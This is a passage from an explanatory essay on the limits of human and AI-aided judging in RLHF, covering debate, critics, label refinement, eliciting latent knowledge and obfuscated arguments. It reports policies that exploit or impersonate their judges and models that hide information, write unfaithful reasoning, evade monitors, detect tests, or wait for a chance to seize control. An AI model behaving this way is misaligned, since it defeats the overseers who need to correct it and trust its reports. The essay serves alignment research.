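An assistant may make exploits rarer, but training then selects for answers that get past both the judge and the assistant. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a policy learned to impersonate its AI judge, is close to what Dai predicted. When the policy trained without a critic, almost all of its outputs contained the impersonation by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge never changed, so the policy had apparently found solutions that led the judge to check less.

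The problem appeared sooner when the judge compared two solutions, as is usual in RLHF. In preliminary tests, keeping the critic fixed while the policy trained worked no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the policy. If the same is true with human judges, a critic that developers train only once may not protect the judges for long.

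Training the critic has its own risks. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another group, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They suspect the problems were too easy, because the group's models could already solve and judge most of them before training.

### More checking, more rejections or less optimization

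William_S offered two hopes in reply. The first was that the judge could spend more effort on each new answer as training samples more of them. Suppose one answer in a million fools the basic judge. Among ten million answers, about ten exploits get through. Now suppose each extra check catches half of the exploits that all earlier checks missed, and the judge makes 2 log₂(k) extra checks on answer number k. The chance that this answer is an exploit that gets through falls to p/k², where p is one in a million. The expected number that ever get through is then

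p × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65p

however long training lasts. Even the ten-millionth answer needs only about 47 extra checks.

That is still far too many for people. The calculation also depends on every check catching something new. If one exploit fools all the checks, repeating them won't catch it. William_S stated a similar condition, that every exploit must fail against any judge with enough computing power.

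His second hope was that the judge could reject anything doubtful, even if this meant losing many good answers. He said both ideas had "IOU status", and they still seem to lack a direct test. Kenton and colleagues' results give the first idea some indirect support, because the policy exploited the judge faster when they restricted the judge's reasoning.

Dai suggested limiting the optimization instead, with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the starting model's answers rather than always taking the best one. If it picks from the top 1%, an exploit that the starting model produces once in a million answers can appear at most once in 10,000. William_S's post also raised the possibility of limiting how far the model moves from human demonstrations, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF.

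Researchers have tested limits on optimization, though mostly in small experiments. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a judge program classified images after seeing 4 of 36 sections. An agent proposed a class and chose which sections to show, and the researchers varied how hard it optimized for the judge's approval. On all six sets of images, the agent's proposals became less accurate as it optimized harder, by 3.1% to 22.8%. In debate, where an opponent chose some of the sections, accuracy stayed roughly flat. But debate was at most 2.9% better than a lone agent that chose sections at random, so in this experiment limiting optimization worked almost as well as adding an opponent.

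In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated debate training with language models by sampling several outputs and keeping the best-scoring one. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but optimizing the critic as well added little.

Stopping training early is another limit, but developers need to know when to stop. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. They could see when accuracy peaked only because they had the right answers, so they consider debate's lasting accuracy more important than its two-point higher peak.

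### Correcting the training data instead

A strict limit on optimization also prevents the policy from unlearning its existing mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied this problem in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, using tasks in mathematics, database programming and safe instruction following. They first trained a large model to imitate unreliable example answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, to train it on unreliable comparisons. In most of the experiments, small models supplied both the examples and the comparisons.

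The large model became more accurate than the examples it had imitated, but the comparisons then added little or nothing. A small β worked best when the comparisons were always right. When they were unreliable, a small β made the model worse, and only a large one allowed any improvement. But a large β also kept the model close to its starting point, which already contained the examples' errors.

Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to correct the examples, a method they call *iterative label refinement*:

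1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, so that it doesn't just repeat mistakes it has memorized.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing one if the judge prefers the new one. At most 15% of the answers change in each round.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the corrected examples, then repeat.

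Suppose half of the existing answers are right, 60% of the new ones are right, and the errors are independent. Both answers are right 30% of the time, and exactly one is right 50% of the time. If the judge picks the right answer in 70% of the cases where only one is right, and the number of replacements isn't limited, 65% of the resulting answers are right, which is better than either source alone. A mistaken pick adds a bad example to the data, but it doesn't create a reward that the policy can optimize without limit.

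The method beat DPO in all four settings where small models provided supervision. The researchers then recruited people to write 1,000 example answers, with one to two minutes for each, and to make comparisons in 30 to 60 seconds. One person explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and a judge replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Refinement kept improving the model over two rounds. DPO improved it slowly when β was large. When β was small, DPO improved it quickly at first but then hardly at all.

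These results don't show that RLHF in general fails when judges are unreliable. Ye and colleagues didn't test the version with a separate reward model, and their hurried judges may have been fairly reliable, since the human results looked most like the simulations with bad examples and good comparisons. In a separate test, replacing examples without any comparisons made the model worse, so the judges' picks still mattered. With perfect comparisons, the corrected examples approached or exceeded the accuracy of a model trained on right answers. Help that improves people's comparisons could be useful here too.

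### Learning from critiques without seeing them later

Critiques can also train the policy without a judge first picking an answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticizes a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The critic doesn't have to know the correct answer, since it might only suggest checking a missing condition.

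Their training method, *on-policy critique distillation*, keeps a critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. The stronger model then processes its original answer twice, with and without the critique, and is trained to make its word-by-word predictions without the critique more like its predictions with it. The model acts as its own teacher and no longer needs the critique after training. This is similar to training a reward model to predict an aided judge without seeing the help, except that here the policy learns directly.

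On instruction-following, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On graduate-level science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The peak is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the highest of ten results on the same 121 questions.

The larger problem is that Jin and colleagues present the method as useful where reliable labels are unavailable, but its correctness check requires knowing which revised answers are right. Some of the improvement may come from that information instead of from the critiques. They compare the trained models only with the starting models, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Training another model with the same correctness check but no critic would be a fairer comparison. For tasks where nobody knows the right answer, an aided judge would have to replace the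 check, and the judge's mistakes would then affect which critiques the model learns from.

Kenton and colleagues instead used known answers to train the assistant, a critic they rewarded when the AI judge reached the right verdict. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for that alone, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge's verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too random.

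### When the assistant does nearly all the judging

Suppose a judge accepts the assistant's verdict in a share d of comparisons and judges the rest alone. The reward model then learns from

P(A preferred to B) = (1 − d) × P_person + d × P_assistant

This is ordinary RLHF when d is 0 and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace the person's, when d is 1. Judges who almost always defer to an assistant are close to the second case.

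The best-known form is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to these principles, then trains on the revisions. Next, it compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices train a reward model. People still choose the principles, but they no longer check how the model applies them to each answer.

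According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the original version used a model to judge which answers were more harmless, while people still judged which were more helpful. Some later methods have the policy judge its own outputs, despite the problem of shared mistakes.

The evidence on how well AI feedback replaces human feedback is mixed. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues that found the two about equally good. The results in *RLTHF* agree for summaries but not for conversations, where GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement.

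*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* removes even the list of principles. The researchers gave a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet one sentence describing one output as more helpful, harmless and honest than another, and used the model to label 5,000 comparisons. An assistant trained on these labels matched one trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. However, another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the result doesn't show whether people would have found them equally good.

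## What no assistant to the judge can repair

Some failures of human feedback would remain even if the assistant made no false claims and cost nothing to use. Better assistants would reduce some of these failures, but others are inherent in training on people's judgments.

| Limit | In principle, or only with present assistants? |
|---|---|
| No assistant states what the policy knows | In principle, if training uses only people's judgments; inspecting the model's internal activity might help |
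| Nobody can find the error in an argument | In principle for fragile arguments, but partly solvable for robust ones |
| An action works for reasons that are too costly to discover | Partly present, since better assistants narrow the gap and better policies widen it |
| Judges want different things | In principle |
| The model behaves differently when nobody is judging it | In principle, though nobody knows how often it would happen |

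### Knowledge that nobody states

Judges who see only part of what happened could ask a model that has information about the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a model to answer such questions honestly.

In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI then carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake. People would approve of the forecast video, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone.

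Developers could add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* translates the information in the predictor's calculations into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video fools people, and the training data has no correct labels for those cases.

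Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but a perfect translator matches only 9,900, so training favors the simulator. If an assistant reduces the errors to 10, the translator still matches 10 fewer labels than the simulator. With no errors the two are tied, so better labels on the same cases can never put the translator ahead.

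To catch a reporter that simulates an observer, people need correct labels for cases that would fool that observer. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The person tampering with the vault exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, but one that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100, gets everything right. That reporter would fail only later, when the AI used an attack based on physics that no person understands.

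They then assume that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all work, and that people get the best help these methods can provide. A reporter can still simulate a person with that help. Such a reporter would mislead people about whatever the predictor has modeled but the aided person doesn't understand. That could be a lot, because training a neural network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one to explain it too. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far less compute to train than a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

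These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case where it fails, so their examples don't show how often it would fail. They also considered penalizing reporters that were complicated, slow, or inconsistent in their answers across cases, but found ways a bad reporter could avoid being ruled out by these penalties. They left open whether a penalty on computing time could work with the right training data. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year.

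Later work supports their premise that models contain information that their answers don't express. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested whether small language models could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was right 89.8% of the time on trials where the model's answers were right 50% of the time. The probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but a probe that worked without the premises did so 82% of the time, so part of the probe's success came from the wording of the conclusions. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that models represent whether a mathematics problem is solvable separately from the answer they will give about it.

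A probe also learns from labels, so it could end up tracking what people would believe. Two other methods train the model itself to reveal more. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second persona that reports on the information the model has. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. Those answers might be true, or they might only match what a slightly more careful person would believe.

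*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an auditor could extract a secret that the researchers already knew. The researchers trained each model to use a fact while denying that it knew it. One model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman, but claimed not to know the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret. The most effective help was to write the first words of the secretive model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Reading the secretive model's internal activity also helped, but less.

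This is encouraging, but the secrets were simple facts that people had chosen, and the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The harder problem in the vault example is knowledge that people may not have concepts for.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal the information the model used either. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

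The article also reports a newer simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible justifications in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, but OpenAI hasn't explained the result or said how many cases there were. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so judges may have less of it to read in the future.

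### Arguments whose error nobody can find

In the earlier debate about prime numbers, Alice claimed there were 170 primes up to 1,000. Bob knew the right count for each half of the range, so he could always pick a half for which Alice's count was wrong. He can't do this with an *obfuscated argument*.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that the claim is false, but no known method can factor such a number in a reasonable time. Alice argues that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but not which one. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked in two, and he has to guess again.

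A judge could probably see through this example, because Bob can explain the quick test. But in 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others found similar arguments in debates between people about physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long and complicated, and a dishonest opponent could always claim that they contained an error somewhere, so the judge couldn't tell them from the dishonest ones. The team hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors, so some of the dishonest arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

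Checking steps at random helps only if there are many errors. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20. If one step is wrong, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If 100 are wrong, the judge has an 88% chance of finding at least one. Judges can trust a long argument if they can check nearly all of it, or if many steps would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed.

In the analogy with complexity theory, this removes much of the power expected of debate. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate could settle any problem in PSPACE, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers, so it is close to the level of ordinary RLHF. The problem also affects amplification, because a subquestion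 may be one that no model can answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the error:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.
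4. Alice earns points if Bob's next estimates contradict his last one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of Bob's next estimates.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one at random. The one she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by just 10 percentage points and she gains little.

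But Bob can treat a good argument the same way. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can still give each a 90% chance. Those estimates are consistent with exactly one subclaim being false, which would make the whole argument fail. Alice again gains little, even though she is right.

The method therefore needs arguments that don't depend too heavily on any single subclaim. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

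P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

When the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that 60 of 90 studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most of them do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. On average 60ε are wrong, so the chance that 15 or more are wrong is at most 60ε/15, or 4ε. This argument has a ρ of 4 although it rests on 90 studies.

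The method also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subquestion that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she can win against any Bob if both assumptions hold. If they don't, Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average without using vastly more computation than she does. So when its assumptions fail, the method tends to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones.

The theorem is still far from a practical method. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability. The limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training would find him.

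Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a serious problem. That seems fair, since physics derivations often need every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and their own method for looser evidence.

### Actions that work for unknown reasons

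A judge could avoid some of these problems by rejecting anything they don't understand. Wei Dai suggested this in a discussion with Christiano, reasoning that amplification would let the judge understand more later.

Christiano objected that an action might work reliably even though it is very hard to discover why. A judge who insists on knowing why could not approve it. Better assistants might eventually explain that action, but by then the policy would have found more sophisticated actions. His example was an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. Rejecting every such proposal would permanently rule out many things AI could do.

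The net loss from rejecting proposals the judge doesn't understand depends on how harmful the bad ones are. Suppose the judge doesn't understand 40 of 100 proposals, and 38 of those would each bring a benefit of 1 while the other 2 would each do harm h. Rejecting all 40 is better than approving them all only if h is more than 19. But if the judge starts approving whatever looks good, training will favor harmful proposals that look good. If 20 of the 40 become harmful, rejecting them all is better if h is more than 1.

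Dai also suggested that the judge could approve actions that had worked in the past. Christiano agreed that this kind of reasoning was too useful to give up, but pointed out how it could go wrong. Suppose an agent assigned to protect a computer network gets a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. It can earn that reward by misleading the attack detector, and its actions will then appear to have worked.

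Christiano had said that when people make sophisticated decisions themselves, they understand why those decisions work. Dai questioned this, because someone who keeps repeating whatever has worked before could also be misled by a faulty detector. The risk is probably greater with a trained agent, since training searches much harder for whatever scores well. Christiano also thought "understanding an action" was hard to define, because any action has consequences nobody foresees.

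Developers can train a policy to give solutions that people can check, but this training may make the policy less capable. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike described an OpenAI experiment with grade-school mathematics problems. Two models learned to write solutions that a small model would accept, one writing correct solutions and the other wrong ones, while the small model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged more accurately and took less time. When the researchers trained only for correctness, people's accuracy fell. But the model that wrote checkable solutions solved fewer problems than it probably could have. Leike suggested letting the model work out the answer privately before writing an explanation, which his group hadn't tried.

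This limit will mostly disappear if explaining an answer becomes little more work than finding it. If explaining remains much more work, judges will have to keep choosing between useful actions and actions they understand.

### Judges who disagree about values

An assistant can settle a disagreement about facts. If two people judging a transit plan disagree because one overestimates its cost, the assistant can show them the budget. It can't settle their disagreement if they agree on the cost but one cares more about low fares and the other about speed.

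Asking how strongly each person feels doesn't settle it either, because the answer depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a rich judge would pay $50 a month for the faster plan, and a poor judge would pay $10 a month for the cheaper one. The faster plan wins in dollars. But if an hour of free time is worth $50 to the rich judge and $5 to the poor one, the rich judge would give up one hour a month and the poor judge two, so the cheaper plan wins in hours.

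Christiano ran into this problem when he considered how an agent should act when unsure what its overseer wants. He proposed measuring every preference against a fixed yardstick, such as a dollar in the user's bank account. He acknowledged that different yardsticks would lead to different behavior, but hoped the difference would usually be unimportant. The difference clearly can be important when judges' circumstances vary as much as these two judges' do. Someone has to choose the yardstick, and no fact an assistant could supply makes one choice correct.

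An assistant can also make judges agree more often by moving them toward its own view. Suppose 60% of judges prefer low fares and 40% prefer speed, and the assistant persuades half of the first group to prefer speed. Now 70% prefer speed, and two randomly chosen judges agree 58% of the time, up from 52%, so the judgments look more reliable. Suppose also that the policy started out proposing both plans equally often and that β is 0.1. Under the formula for the best policy, it would propose the cheaper plan 98% of the time based on the judges' original preferences, but the faster plan more than 99.9% of the time after the assistant influenced them.

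Perhaps those judges learned something that would have changed anyone's mind, but we can't tell from their votes. Developers could give some judges an assistant that favors speed and others one that favors low fares. If judges mostly agree with whichever assistant they had, the choice of assistant is deciding the result. This is plausible, because in Costello and colleagues' experiment the same model could move people's beliefs about conspiracy theories in either direction. A more careful assistant could reduce this influence, but the original disagreement about values would remain.

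### Behavior outside the judged sample

Assistants to the judge address only one of Christiano's two reasons for expecting trouble from simple RLHF, the difficulty of judging consequences. His other reason was that a model might behave well until it has an opportunity to cause harm, and even perfect judgments can't rule that out.

Suppose one policy always behaves well, and another behaves well except when it has a chance to seize control of the computers it runs on. If that chance never comes up in training, the two produce the same outputs and a perfect judge gives them the same rewards. The training signal then doesn't favor the safe policy, just as it didn't favor the direct translator over the human simulator.

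Rare failures are hard to exclude even without any such plan. If judges check n randomly chosen outputs and all of them are good, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 250,000 outputs, that limit is about 1 in 83,000, so a model that answers a million questions a day could still fail about 12 times a day. This calculation assumes the model faces the same kinds of questions in use as in training.

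Models sometimes detect when someone is testing them. Exame reports on a November 2026 study in which OpenAI looked for written signs of this in six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A model that writes this doesn't necessarily behave differently, and a model could also suspect a test without writing so.

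Testing can still catch a model that recognizes only some tests. If a model recognizes 80% of tests and behaves badly whenever it doesn't suspect one, there is an 89% chance that it will behave badly in at least one of ten independent tests. A model that waits for a real opportunity is harder to catch, because the test has to imitate that opportunity convincingly.

Researchers disagree about how serious this limit is. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the 2018 amplification experiments, thinks that a model waiting for an opportunity to seize power could probably do so even if all its feedback had been perfect. He thinks using RLHF with unaided human judges on powerful AI is pretty likely, but not certain, to go badly. He favors giving judges AI help and having a *red team* of people supply some of the training cases by searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. This enlarges the judged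 sample, but no red team could find the trigger if a model misbehaved only when shown the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number.

Evan Hubinger expects that when models learn goals of their own, gaming their training will often help them achieve those goals. He therefore wants overseers to inspect a model's internal workings throughout training, not just its outputs. An assistant could help with that inspection, but it would be judging the model itself instead of its answers.

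Christiano considers it an open empirical question whether models will become deceptive in this way despite simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. This seems right, because the example of the two policies shows that training can't exclude such a model, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce one.

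Leike also wants more experiments, including on whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to behave well on tasks that people can't judge. In one OpenAI experiment he describes, a larger model learned from labels produced by a small model. The larger model became more accurate than the small one on a range of language tasks, but only barely at predicting which answers people prefer. Leike sees that small gain as some evidence that RLHF with unaided people won't keep working as models improve, although people's mistakes may differ from a small model's.

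He is more hopeful about deception. If misbehavior is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor as capable as the agent should catch it, as long as developers can get the monitor to use its full ability. He admits that a model could still wait and misbehave only in very rare cases. The monitor would also have to notice what a similar model tries to hide, and GPT-6.2 Astra missed about half of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it could read that model's reasoning.
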